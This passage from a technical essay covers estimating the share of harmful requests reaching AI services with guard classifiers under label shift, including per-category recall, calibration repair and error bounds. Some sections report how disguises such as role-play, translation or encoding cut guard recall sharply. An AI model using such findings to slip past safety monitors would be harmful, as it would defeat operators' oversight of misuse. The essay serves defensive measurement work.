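The top row is the request from the earlier worked example, and the binary correction moves its score in the wrong direction. A better estimate of the total harmful share would barely help. Even an operator who knew that this share was still exactly 1% would leave all three scores at 0.30, because the binary score discards the information that distinguishes the three requests.

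### How uneven is recall in real guard models?

If a classifier had the same recall for every category, its pooled recall would not depend on the mix and the binary estimate of total harm would be right. Guard models vary a lot in how close they come to this. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 24 systems on 300 benign prompts and 1,100 harmful ones, 100 from each of eleven categories. Average recall across the systems ranged from 66% for "integrity and quality" to 91% for harm to minors. Across tests on prompts and responses, they found thirty cases in which a system's recall for one category was at least 20 percentage points below its overall recall.

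The last two columns below apply the formula above to three of these systems. They assume that the operator measured recall on an even mix of the eleven categories and that all harmful requests then shifted to the category with the lowest or highest recall. Real shifts would be milder, so these values are the outer limits.

| System | Overall recall | Lowest category | Highest category | Estimate ÷ true share, all harm in lowest | Estimate ÷ true share, all harm in highest |
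|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict mode | 94.9% | 85% (hate speech) | 100% | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted as a classifier | 89.5% | 64% (hate speech) | 99.8% | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 74.1% | 38% (harmful manipulation) | 95% | 0.50 | 1.29 |

With the best system, a binary count of total harm could be off by about a tenth at worst. With OpenAI's moderation service, it could miss half. I would not rely heavily on the exact limits, because each category's recall is uncertain by about nine points either way, and taking the highest and lowest of eleven noisy figures exaggerates the spread. On the other hand, Waibl and colleagues used only clear-cut prompts and no real traffic, and recall on borderline requests could well be more uneven across categories.

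Equal recall across categories protects the estimate of the total, but not the scores of individual requests. If the classifier in the example had caught 88% of both categories, the binary estimate would have been correct at 1%, but the request in the top row would have kept its score of 0.30 even though cyberattacks had quadrupled.

### The 2005 exchange

Machine-learning researchers argued about this problem two decades ago when debating ROC curves, which plot a classifier's recall against its false-positive rate at every threshold. Researchers liked these curves partly because, under label shift, the curves stay the same when one class becomes more common.

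Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against assuming that the ROC curve stays the same when class shares change. They argued that the curve would probably change too when the classes contain causally relevant subclasses whose frequencies vary at different rates, or when the features cause the class.

Their example of the latter was a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and the calendar is free. Suppose each condition holds independently on half of all days, and a classifier predicts golf whenever the weather is pleasant. It is wrong on a third of the days without golf. In a summer when 80% of days are pleasant, golf becomes more common, and the classifier is wrong on two-thirds of the days without it, because most of those days are now pleasant days when the golfer was busy.

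Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, thought this claim was overstated. They accepted the golf example but answered that in many domains the class causes the features. For example, an infection causes fever and coughing. More people are infected in an epidemic, but barring a mutation, the symptoms keep the same proportions to one another. They also described a factory where ageing heaters produce more defective fluorescent tubes, with defects that look the same as before. Harmful requests may or may not keep the same features in this way when they become more common.

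They conceded the point about subclasses, though. Their own example was mobile phone fraud, which Fawcett had worked on. Legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone for emergencies, and fraudsters may have their own subpopulations. If fraud grows because one kind of fraudster multiplies, the average fraudster's behaviour changes, and recall and the false-positive rate may change with it, even though the class causes the features.

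A single "harmful" label, which puts scams and network intrusions in one class, is a clear example of this problem. The benign label has the same weakness, and benign requests are nearly all of the traffic. Suppose a tenth of benign requests are questions about computer security, and the classifier wrongly flags 3.2% of these and 0.2% of the rest. The overall false-positive rate is 0.5%. If security questions double to a fifth of benign traffic, perhaps because students are taking a security course, the rate rises to 0.8%. With 1% of traffic harmful and recall unchanged at 88%, an operator still using the 0.5% rate would estimate the harmful share at 1.34% and mistakenly report a rise in misuse.

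Fawcett and Flach closed by asking what researchers should do instead of making the assumption, since nobody has a reason to change their practice without a better alternative.

### Splitting the harmful class

The alternative is to estimate the subclasses. González and colleagues note that a shift caused by hidden subclasses becomes ordinary label shift once the subclasses are observed. To measure the effect of leaving the subclasses hidden, they trained classifiers to separate positive from negative Amazon reviews, with two-thirds of the positive reviews from one product category and a third from another. They then changed the share of positive reviews by adding or removing only those from the larger group.

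Compared with when both groups moved together, the methods that adjust for label shift, including the confusion-matrix method and EM, became less accurate, while plain counting of predictions became more accurate. When positive reviews became rare, most of the remaining ones came from the group that the classifier recognised less well, and the ones it missed partly cancelled its usual overestimate. This cancellation was luck, so an operator can't rely on it, but it shows that label-shift correction on classes that are too coarse can be worse than no correction.

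The operator may not need labels for the subclasses. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* (2011) describes an algorithm that splits each class into unknown subclasses and re-estimates their shares from unlabelled data. It assumes that every change in the data comes from a change in those shares. On synthetic and remote-sensing data, it adapted better than methods that re-estimate only the class shares. An earlier version, *Improving Classification under Changes in Class and Within-Class Distributions* (2009), performed about as well as a class-level method in tests where the subclasses had not changed.

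For misuse, it is harder to decide how finely to split the harmful label. Splitting it into fraud and cyberattack restores the label-shift assumption only if the mix of requests within each category stays the same, and Anthropic's study of banned accounts suggests that the mix within cyberattack changes. The operator could split cyberattack as well, and then split phishing by target or by language. González and colleagues remark in a footnote that any distribution can be written as a mixture of possibly infinitely many simple ones, so in theory splitting could turn any shift into label shift. But the operator would then have more shares to estimate than the data could support. González and colleagues instead assume a limited number of real sub-populations.

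Each split requires more labelled data, because every new class needs its own row in the confusion matrix. With all 1,100 harmful prompts, Waibl and colleagues could measure a system's overall recall to within about three points, but with 100 prompts per category the uncertainty was about nine points. Splitting each category into five would leave 20 prompts in each new category and raise the uncertainty to close to 20 points.

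Training suffers too, though the evidence for this is weaker. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a pair of safety classifiers for Polish, did relatively poorly on crime, and its developers suggest this may be because crime made up only 4.5% of the training samples. But the models did even worse on hate speech, which the developers attribute to the subjectivity of the labels.

The other cost is confusion between neighbouring classes. Suppose the operator splits cyberattacks into malware and intrusion. The classifier catches half of each, as before, but it labels 30% of malware requests as malware and 20% as intrusion, and does the reverse for intrusion requests. Leaving the other classes aside, if u and v are the shares of traffic that it labels malware and intrusion, solving the equations gives

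malware = 6u − 4v

intrusion = 6v − 4u

total = 2u + 2v.

If u and v have equal and independent errors, the error in each part is about two and a half times the error in the total. The operator can merge classes that look exactly alike without losing anything. Problems arise when classes differ enough that merging them violates the label-shift assumption, but are too similar to estimate well separately.

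Splitting a category is therefore worthwhile when the classifier treats its two parts differently and their shares change separately. Published lists of harm categories were made for other purposes. Waibl and colleagues wanted an exhaustive and balanced list. They found that some existing lists had more than 50 categories, while others had several for cyberattacks but combined assault, drug offences and harassment into one. Their eleven categories would be a reasonable start for label-shift correction, but an operator should expect to split some and merge others after checking how its own classifier scores them.

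No list of harm categories helps with one that nobody has labelled yet. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, simulated this by holding ten harm categories out of their method's training and then sending in each one as an attack campaign. Their method wraps an existing safety classifier and uses its internal representations to estimate the chance that each prediction is wrong. It reverses predictions that are probably wrong and treats a change in the estimates as a sign of drift. It detected all ten campaigns in a dedicated test, and most episodes of drift needed no change to the classifier. The problem is close to that of a changing harm mix, but the method estimates errors rather than the share of requests under each label, so the results provide little evidence about label-shift correction.

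### Requests that belong to several categories

So far we have assumed that each request belongs to exactly one class, but some requests belong to several. Someone who asks for a phishing email and a fake bank login page is attempting both fraud and a cyberattack. Some classifiers, such as OpenAI's moderation service, score each category separately. The correction formula divides by the total over all classes, which makes sense only if the classes are mutually exclusive.

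Another option is to run a separate binary correction for each category, comparing fraud with everything else and then cyberattacks with everything else. "Everything else" is also a mixture, so the same problem remains, but it is milder here because benign requests dominate that mixture both before and after the shift. In the example, this approach estimates fraud at 0.26% and cyberattacks at 0.74%, when the true shares are 0.20% and 0.80%. This is much better than using a single harmful label, but the fraud estimate is still almost a third too high because some of the new cyberattacks look like fraud.

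Moreo, Francisco and Sebastiani (2022), in *Multi-Label Quantification*, call this approach naive because it treats the categories as independent. The textbook alternative gives every combination its own class, so "fraud and cyberattack" is a separate class from "fraud" or "cyberattack" alone. This makes the classes mutually exclusive, but n categories allow 2ⁿ combinations, or 8,192 for the thirteen categories in OpenAI's service. Most would have few examples or none, and a classifier trained this way cannot predict a combination missing from its training data.

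The paper proposes estimators that learn how the categories tend to occur together, and on 15 public datasets they beat the one-at-a-time approach by a large margin. But they also assume that those patterns persist, which could stop being true if, for example, a new phishing kit tied fraud to cyberattacks more closely than before. I suspect the practical choice for most operators is one-at-a-time correction, plus a separate class for each of the two or three most common combinations.

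### Attack technique as a second dimension

Harmful requests also differ in how users phrase them. A user can ask for malware outright, or disguise the request with a role-play, a translation or an encoding. Each category is therefore a mixture of techniques, and the classifier's recall on it changes when users switch techniques, even if they keep asking for the same things.

The differences between techniques can be larger than those between topics. Waibl and colleagues applied a range of disguises to the same base prompts, which kept the topics constant. Across 19 systems, median recall ranged from 12% to 96% depending on the disguise. For disguised benign prompts, the median false-positive rate was zero with some techniques and 46% with another.

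Suppose that 80% of cyberattack requests are plain and 20% are disguised, and that the classifier catches 70% of the plain requests and 20% of the disguised ones. Recall for the category is then 60%. If the disguised share doubles to 40%, recall drops to 50%. An operator who estimates cyberattacks separately from fraud but still assumes 60% recall will underestimate cyberattacks.

*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) offers an assumption that fits this case. Let z be an observable feature of the request, such as the technique. The class shares p(y|z) may change differently for each value of z, but the distribution of requests with a given class and z, p(x|y, z), stays fixed. The operator then corrects for the shift using separate weights for each value of z, q(y|z)/p(y|z).

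For example, a jailbreak template might spread on social media and attract people who only want to see whether it works. If the harmful share of requests that use the template falls from 30% to 10%, a score of 0.30 for one of those requests should drop to 0.10. A request that has the same score but doesn't use the template should stay at 0.30.

Dividing the traffic by technique as well as topic requires data for more cells. The eleven topics and thirteen techniques in *BELLS-O* would make 143 combinations before counting benign requests. *Domain Adaptation in Highly Imbalanced and Overlapping Datasets* (2020) also divides the data into subspaces so that label shift holds within each. It finds that the noise grows with the square root of the number of subspaces when they are about equal in size, so thirteen techniques would make it about 3.6 times as large. Some already rare classes would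 be even rarer in certain subspaces. The operator also has to recognise the technique in unlabelled traffic, which is hard when the technique is a new disguise designed to avoid recognition.

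## Are misuse classifiers calibrated well enough for the correction to work?

Misuse classifiers are probably not calibrated well enough without adjustment. In published measurements, guard models' scores are too extreme and their errors lean towards "safe", but EM uses every score as if it were an accurate probability. An operator can correct much of this miscalibration with labelled requests from the source period, though temperature scaling, the most popular method, does little to help EM.

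### Why EM needs calibrated scores and BBSE does not

BBSE uses error rates that the operator has measured, so it doesn't need calibrated scores, as long as those rates stay the same after deployment and the confusion matrix is invertible. EM relies only on the scores to account for the classifier's errors, so it estimates the mix incorrectly if they are miscalibrated.

An example from Garg and colleagues, with numbers added, shows how far off it can be. Two classes are equally common in the source period. The classifier attaches 90% confidence to every prediction but is right only 80% of the time, in both classes. One class then shrinks to 10% of traffic. The classifier predicts that class for 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of requests. EM trusts the 90%, so it in effect solves

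0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.26

and gets a = 20%, twice the true share. BBSE uses the measured 80% instead and gets 10%.

In general, if α is the true share, c the stated confidence and r the actual accuracy, EM's error in this example is

(1 − 2α)(c − r) / (2c − 1).

The error is zero when the classifier is calibrated (c = r), but also when the mix hasn't changed (α = 0.5), so an operator who tries EM while the mix is stable would see no error even if the classifier is miscalibrated.

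BBSE avoids this problem only when estimating the mix. To correct individual scores, the operator still has to apply the correction formula, which assumes the scores are calibrated, whichever method supplied the weights. Alexandari and colleagues warn that using BBSE's weights this way on uncalibrated scores can lower accuracy. In *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, Alsulaimawi (2026) explains that the formula relies on the likelihood ratio p(x|harmful)/p(x|benign), which doesn't depend on the mix but which an operator can extract only from calibrated scores.

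Small calibration errors matter most when the predicted probability is near 0 or 1. Suppose misuse falls from 1% of traffic to 0.1%, and a request had a 95% chance of being harmful before the fall. Its correct new probability is 65%. If the classifier had scored it at 99%, the correction would return 91%, so a four-point error would grow to about 25 points.

### What a 2024 study found

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine open guard models on twelve public benchmarks. These models answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". The paper rescaled each model's raw scores for the two words to add up to one.

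They measured expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they sorted predictions into 15 equal-width bins by confidence in the predicted class. In each bin they took the gap between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, then averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

The table gives ECE for the six models that can classify prompts. The first three columns of figures are averages over seven benchmarks. The last column gives ECE on a separate set of jailbreak prompts, before any recalibration.

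| Guard model | No repair | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 59.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 46.2% |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 40.4% |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 54.4% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 34.9% |

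On model responses, average ECE ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%, and jailbreaks harmed calibration much less. Several models, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. Their error rates also differed between safe and harmful inputs. On one benchmark, for example, Llama Guard 3 flagged 4% of safe prompts and missed 35% of harmful ones.

EM needs a classifier that is calibrated on the operator's own source traffic, which these figures don't directly measure. The share of harmful prompts in the benchmarks ranged from 13% to 100%. Even a model perfectly calibrated for its own traffic would show an error on an all-harmful benchmark, because every harm score below 1 would be too low. Some of the measured miscalibration therefore comes from label shift.

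Temperature scaling, one way to repair calibration, divides the raw scores by a constant T chosen on labelled data. A T above 1 pulls every probability towards an even split without changing any decision. Liu and colleagues fitted T on one small benchmark and used it on all the others, which partly explains why it worked poorly. On one of those other benchmarks, this T reduced Llama Guard's calibration error from 28.6% to 26.0%, while a T fitted on 100 labelled examples from the same collection as the test data reduced it to 19.9%. An operator should therefore fit T on its own traffic.

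Contextual calibration needs no labels. It gives the model an empty prompt, such as a single space, and divides the scores for real prompts by the scores for the empty one. This has the same form as the label-shift correction, but the weights come from the empty prompt instead of from traffic. WildGuard rated a space 99.5% safe, so the method shifted all its scores strongly towards "unsafe". Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell to almost zero on the two all-harmful benchmarks, but rose from 34% to 59% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where 31% of prompts are harmful.

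Batch calibration, the third method in the study, treats the average score over the unlabelled test data as bias and removes it. When most of the data really is harmful, this removes the signal that label-shift methods use. Batch calibration raised WildGuard's ECE on the all-harmful HarmBench prompts from 6% to 31%, and Liu and colleagues suspect that label shift caused the method's poor results.

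### Newer guard models

Newer models are still miscalibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared eleven guard models on seven benchmarks. Average ECE was 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 12.7% for Llama Guard 4 and 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard. The paper's own model had the lowest average, at 8.8%. Llama Guard 3's result isn't comparable with its much higher ECE in the 2024 study, which used a different set of benchmarks.

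The same comparison includes log loss, the average of −log(probability given to the true label), which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It was 0.47 for Llama Guard 3 and 1.69 for Llama Guard 4. Assigning 50% to every example would give 0.69. Llama Guard 4 must therefore be almost certain and wrong on a fair number of examples, which is barely reflected in its ECE. This is a problem for EM because it also uses logarithms of the scores.

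General-purpose language models that operators prompt to act as moderators can be worse calibrated. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 37% and needed a temperature of 9 to bring it down to 12%. At that temperature, a score of 99.9% becomes 68%. Temperature scaling reduced Qwen2.5-32B's ECE from 12.5% to 3.8%.

The correction is even harder to apply to guards that reason before giving a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared two guards for text and images. The one that outputs only a label had an ECE of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. The one that reasons first put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. The correction formula can't change a score of exactly 0 or 1, so EM would stop after one round and return the plain count of flags. An operator could instead score each request by how often requests with the same verdict were harmful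 in the source period. If 65% of flagged requests were harmful, every flagged request would get a score of 0.65. Garg and colleagues show that scores built this way are always calibrated, but these scores contain no more information than BBSE uses.

Some developers work on calibration during training. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains guard models to score paraphrases consistently, which also improves their calibration. *ProbGuard* (2026) trains a guard to output a calibrated risk directly, though it checks the result against an estimated risk. Temperature scaling remains a standard way to improve calibration, and *UniGuard* (2026) applies it to every model whose class scores are available.

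### Bias-corrected temperature scaling

Temperature scaling pulls scores towards equal shares for all classes, even though most of the traffic is benign. If a request's scores match the source mix in the earlier example (99% benign, 0.8% fraud and 0.2% cyberattack), scaling with T = 2 changes them to 88%, 8% and 4%. Across ordinary traffic, this would make harm look many times more common than it is. Fitting T on labelled data reduces this error, but the fitted value is a compromise between fixing overconfidence and keeping the average scores right.

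Bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS), which Alexandari and colleagues proposed, adds one constant per class. If sⱼ is the original score for class j, the calibrated score is

gⱼ = exp(log(sⱼ)/T + bⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(log(sᵢ)/T + bᵢ).

The operator chooses T and the constants b to minimise log loss on held-out, labelled source data. In the example, constants of 0 for benign, −2.4 for fraud and −3.1 for cyberattack would leave the probabilities for the request above unchanged. With these constants, T = 2 would pull all other requests towards the source mix instead of towards equal shares. With two classes, BCTS is the same as Platt scaling, a much older method.

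Alexandari and colleagues tested five calibration settings with EM, BBSE and RLLS, the regularised version of BBSE. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and retinal scans graded for diabetic eye disease. For each CIFAR setting, they trained ten networks and ran ten random trials on each network. The table shows results for three of the five settings on CIFAR-10, with severe shift and 8,000 examples. The last three columns give the typical squared error in the weights, in thousandths.

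| Calibration | ECE | Log loss | EM | BBSE | RLLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.70% | 0.299 | 7.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.00% | 0.292 | 6.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| BCTS | 0.92% | 0.272 | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.93 |

Temperature scaling removed most of the ECE but hardly helped EM. BCTS lowered ECE only slightly further but cut EM's error by a factor of about thirty. Vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and constant, did about as well as BCTS. Calibration made little difference to BBSE and RLLS.

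ECE measures calibration only for the predicted class and ignores the direction of errors, so a model with a low ECE may still be unfit for EM. This weakens the guard-model evidence, whether that evidence is favorable or unfavorable. Alexandari and colleagues found that log loss was a better guide to how much a calibration method would help. It would help if guard-model developers published log loss more often.

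The retinal scans are the closest match to misuse data in these experiments because one class dominates, with 73% of the source scans healthy. When that share rose to 90%, EM with BCTS had a lower error than BBSE or RLLS. With 1,500 held-out scans, it raised accuracy by 3.7 points, compared with 2.1 for EM with temperature scaling. On the same scans, EM with temperature scaling lowered accuracy by about 92 points when the source priors were counted from labels. With BCTS, it made no difference whether the priors came from labels or from average scores, because fitting the constants forces each class's average score to equal its share of the labelled data.

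On CIFAR-100 under mild shift, however, RLLS had lower error than EM when there was plenty of data, even after BCTS. An operator with dozens of narrow harm categories might see a similar result.

The larger obstacle for misuse classifiers is getting enough labelled examples of rare classes. The smallest CIFAR-10 runs used 2,000 held-out images, or about 200 per class. A random sample of 10,000 requests with the example's source mix would contain about 20 cyberattack requests to fit that class's constant. The operator can label extra requests that the classifier flagged, but has to weight them back to their true frequency before fitting.

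### Why more traffic doesn't help

Garg and colleagues split EM's error into two parts. In simplified form, their bound on the error in the estimated weights is

error ≤ A / (σ√m) + Cε / σ,

where A and C are constants and m is the number of unlabelled target requests. The calibration error ε is the typical gap between the scores and the true class frequencies in the source period. The quantity σ measures how well the scores separate the classes.

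The left-hand term is sampling error, which halves when traffic quadruples, and the right-hand term is miscalibration, which doesn't depend on the amount of traffic. In the two-class example, EM would settle on 20% instead of 10% even with a billion requests. For a large AI service, sampling error in the common classes soon becomes negligible, leaving miscalibration as the main source of error.

The calibration error has two parts. The first comes from fitting the recalibration method on only n labelled source examples, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The second is error that the chosen method cannot remove with any amount of data, such as a bias toward one class when the method is temperature scaling.

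Both terms in the bound are divided by σ, so calibration alone isn't enough. A classifier that gave every request the scores 99%, 0.8% and 0.2% could be perfectly calibrated in the source period, but σ would be zero and its scores couldn't be used to estimate a new mix. Garg and colleagues prove that even with a calibrated classifier, EM needs the same kind of invertible confusion matrix as BBSE.

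Calibration also has to hold for all the scores together. It isn't enough to check that 30% of requests with a fraud score of 0.3 are fraud, and then do the same for cyberattacks. Garg and colleagues constructed a three-class example that passes this check for every class. When the true mix changed from equal shares to 80%, 10% and 10%, EM estimated 83.5%, 8.0% and 8.4%, even with unlimited data. That error is small, but an operator who checks each category separately wouldn't notice it.

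### When the operator already knows the new share

An operator might learn what share of current requests is harmful by having people label a random sample of current traffic, called an audit sample. Adjusting the scores until their average matches that share then seems enough. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) examines this problem for banks, which often have an estimate of how many current borrowers will default but don't yet know which ones.

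Matching the average doesn't determine the individual scores. The bank could multiply every probability by the same number and cap the results at 1, apply the label-shift formula, or fit a curve with the right average. Each method relies on a different assumption about what has changed.

Tasche's example has a default rate of 1% in the source data and a known rate of 5% in the target data. Tasche deliberately chose target scores that don't fit any mixture of the source score distributions for defaulters and non-defaulters, so the label-shift assumption is false. The label-shift formula then gave probabilities that averaged 6.0% instead of 5%. Such a mismatch is a useful warning sign, but only when the target rate comes from an outside source. EM chooses the rate that makes the average match, so its result would normally pass this check even when the label-shift assumption is false.

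Tasche also calculated the AUROC that each set of corrected probabilities would imply if they were true. Label shift leaves AUROC unchanged, so the implied value should have stayed at 0.80. The label-shift formula implied 0.93, as if the classifier had become much better at telling defaulters from non-defaulters just because default had become more common. Capped multiplication matched the 5% average exactly but implied 0.95.

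Tasche proposes methods that match both the known share of positive cases and the AUROC from before the shift. They give flatter, more cautious probabilities, but they also rest on an assumption and don't fully agree with one another. For a misuse classifier, knowing the share of harmful requests determines the average harm score, but not whether a particular request should score 0.3 or 0.6.

### Prediction sets instead of probabilities

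Conformal prediction doesn't require calibrated scores. It gives each request a set of possible labels, such as "benign or fraud", rather than a probability. The set is built to contain the true label at a chosen rate, say 90% of the time. The operator measures how poorly the model's predictions fit the true labels on held-out data, uses those measurements to set a cutoff, and includes every label that fits better than the cutoff. Badly calibrated scores make the sets larger, but the sets still contain the true label at the chosen rate. Label shift breaks this guarantee unless the operator weights each held-out example by its class's new share of requests divided by its old share.

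Choi (2026), in *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift*, tested such weights on synthetic data where the label is a number and the prediction set is an interval. Under the largest shift, unweighted intervals contained the true value 83.9% of the time instead of 90%. Weighted intervals stayed at 90% with all three scoring rules Choi used, though the choice of rule changed their width by up to 43% when training data was scarce. Choi gave the method the exact size of the shift, which an operator would have to estimate.

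For misuse, a guarantee that prediction sets contain the true label for 90% of all traffic is of little use. If 99% of requests are benign, a classifier that always answers "benign" meets the guarantee but misses every attack. The operator would need to set a separate cutoff for each class, so that 90% of fraud requests get a set that includes fraud. Under label shift, this requires no weights because the scores within each class haven't changed. However, the sets don't give the probability that a request is harmful, so they can't replace probabilities in a review queue or an account's risk score. They also depend on the label-shift assumption as much as EM does, and reweighted sets have failed on safety classifiers.

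## Can the mix be estimated when harmful requests are rare and their shares keep moving?

If label shift holds, an operator can estimate a harmful share of 1% from unlabelled traffic fairly well. At 0.1%, the estimate depends almost entirely on how precisely the operator knows the classifier's false-positive rate. A moving mix makes estimation harder because older traffic no longer reflects the current shares, so the operator has less data to average over.

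### Small errors in the false-positive rate

Suppose that 0.1% of requests are harmful and the classifier's recall is 90%. The operator measured a false-positive rate of 0.50%, but the real rate is 0.55%. The classifier then flags

0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.0055 = 0.6395%

of the traffic, and the operator estimates the harmful share as

(0.006395 − 0.005) / (0.90 − 0.005) = 0.156%.

One extra false alarm in every 2,000 benign requests would lead the operator to report 56% more misuse than there is. The same error matters much less when harmful requests are common.

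| True harmful share | Estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.055% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 0.156% | 56% |
| 0.01% | 0.066% | about 560% |

If the real false-positive rate were 0.40%, the estimate for a true share of 0.1% would fall slightly below zero. Errors in recall change the estimate far less. If the real recall were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would be 0.089%.

To know a false-positive rate of about 0.5% to within 0.05 points at 95% confidence, the operator needs

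1.96² × 0.005 × 0.995 / 0.0005² ≈ 76,000

labelled benign requests. That still leaves the harmful share uncertain by about 0.056 points either way. Getting within a tenth of a 0.1% share would take about 2.4 million. Labelling a random sample of about 12,000 current requests would measure the share as precisely as the 76,000 do, but the operator would have to repeat it whenever the mix might have moved.

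### The BBSE error bound

Lipton and colleagues give a general bound on the error in BBSE's weights. If n is the number of labelled source requests, m the number of unlabelled target requests and k the number of classes, then with high probability

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (C/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m),

where ŵ is the estimated vector of weights, w the true one and C a constant.

The first term in the brackets comes from noise in the source data, which makes the confusion matrix inexact. It grows with ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights, so larger shifts are harder to estimate. With three classes and no shift, ‖w‖² is 3. In the earlier example, where fraud and cyberattacks swap shares, the weights are 1, 0.25 and 4, and ‖w‖² is about 17.

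The second term is noise in the target traffic. It shrinks as more requests arrive and grows with the number of classes.

The factor 1/σ² multiplies both terms, where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix whose entries are joint probabilities. σ is zero when the classifier can't tell some classes apart, and small whenever a class is rare. Even for a perfect classifier, σ equals the share of the rarest class in the source data. If cyberattacks make up 0.2% of that data, σ is at most about 0.002, so 1/σ² is at least about 250,000.

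The bound holds only if n > 80 log(n)/σ². For a perfect classifier and a category with a 0.2% share, this requires about 400 million labelled requests. The classifier in the fraud example catches only half of cyberattacks, which roughly halves σ and raises the requirement to more than 1.7 billion.

No operator has that many labels, but BBSE can work with far fewer. The proof uses a single worst-case figure for the error of the whole matrix, although the cells for a rare class have much smaller sampling errors. A million randomly chosen source requests would include about 2,000 cyberattacks, enough to measure recall on them to within about two percentage points. The condition is therefore a poor guide to how much data to collect, but it shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as a class becomes rare.

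Experiments by Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, suggest that BBSE becomes less accurate when some classes are rare in the training data. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 after making some classes much rarer than others. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated mix, which is zero for a perfect estimate. When the rarest class was about a fifth as common as the most common class, BBSE's error was at most 0.07. When it was about a fiftieth as common, BBSE's error ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 depending on the target mix, while EM's stayed below 0.4.

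The ranking reversed on an imbalanced version of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, where BBSE's error was about 0.3 and EM's about 1.5. Imbalance alone therefore doesn't determine which method fails. The imbalance in the fraud example is far greater than in the CIFAR-100 tests, with 495 benign requests for every cyberattack.

### What a rebalanced source set fixes

The operator can measure the classifier's error rates on a separate sample for each class, because under label shift those rates don't depend on the mix. The labelled requests therefore don't have to match the natural proportions. With equal numbers of benign, fraud and cyberattack requests, the classifier in the example would meet the condition with fewer than 40,000 labelled requests instead of 1.7 billion.

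This improvement is partly illusory because the bound measures absolute errors. A balanced set of that size contains fewer than 13,000 benign requests, enough to estimate a false-positive rate of 0.5% only to within about 0.12 percentage points. The resulting uncertainty in the harmful share is larger than the share itself, which is 0.1%. It is better to rebalance by adding harmful examples and keeping all the benign ones.

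Alsulaimawi compares two ways to rebalance the data used to train a classifier. Randomly discarding examples of the common class leaves the likelihood ratio between the classes unbiased but makes its estimate noisier. Creating synthetic examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones changes that class's distribution, and the distortion disappears only as the number of real examples grows. Harmful prompts written by a language model would probably cause a similar problem, because they may not follow the same distribution as real attacks.

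Training on balanced data also pushes the useful scores into a narrow range. If half the training data is harmful but only 0.1% of traffic is, a request with a 30% chance of being harmful should score about 99.8%. The operator then has to distinguish 99.8% from 99.9%, a range where guard models' scores are hard to trust.

Rebalancing the source data does not reduce noise in the target traffic. If 100 of 100,000 new requests are harmful, the classifier flags about 90 of them and about 500 benign requests. Random variation in the total number of flags makes the estimate uncertain by about 53 harmful requests either way, even if the operator knows recall and the false-positive rate exactly.

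A single category is harder to estimate. Suppose only ten of those requests are cyberattacks and the classifier has the error rates from the fraud example. It correctly labels about five of them and mislabels about 200 benign requests as cyberattacks. Ignoring the other categories, the estimated number of cyberattacks is uncertain by about 56 either way, more than five times the true number. Reducing that uncertainty to five per 100,000 requests would take a sample of more than 12 million.

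### Bounds for EM and contaminated traffic

Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves bounds for the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is what EM computes. They hold for a finite amount of traffic and allow some requests to come from none of the known classes. For an ideal classifier, which gives the exact source-period probabilities, the bound has the form

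error² ≤ A × (λ + k log(m/k) / m).

The error is the sum of the absolute errors in the estimated shares, λ is the share of foreign requests, and A depends on how distinct the known classes are. A third term, omitted here, sets the bound's confidence level. The bound holds for any kind of foreign request, and it supports Saerens and colleagues' observation that EM was more robust than the confusion-matrix method.

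This robustness is weak for rare harms. Lecestre finds that contamination does little damage as long as λ, the foreign share of traffic, is small compared with k log(m/k)/m, where k is the number of classes and m is the number of requests. With three classes and a million requests, that quantity corresponds to about 38 requests. If 0.01% of traffic is foreign, the bound allows an error of around one percentage point, multiplied by a constant. One percentage point is ten times a harmful share of 0.1%.

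The constants are also very large. One constant in the underlying bound is 2.1 million, so with three classes the bound is informative only above roughly 110 million requests. EM may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

When the classifier isn't ideal, Lecestre's bound multiplies the classifier's errors by the largest weight, so if cyberattacks have become four times as common, those errors count four times as much. All of these results concern contamination that doesn't respond to the data. Lecestre leaves the stronger, adversarial kind for future work.

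### How long should the window be?

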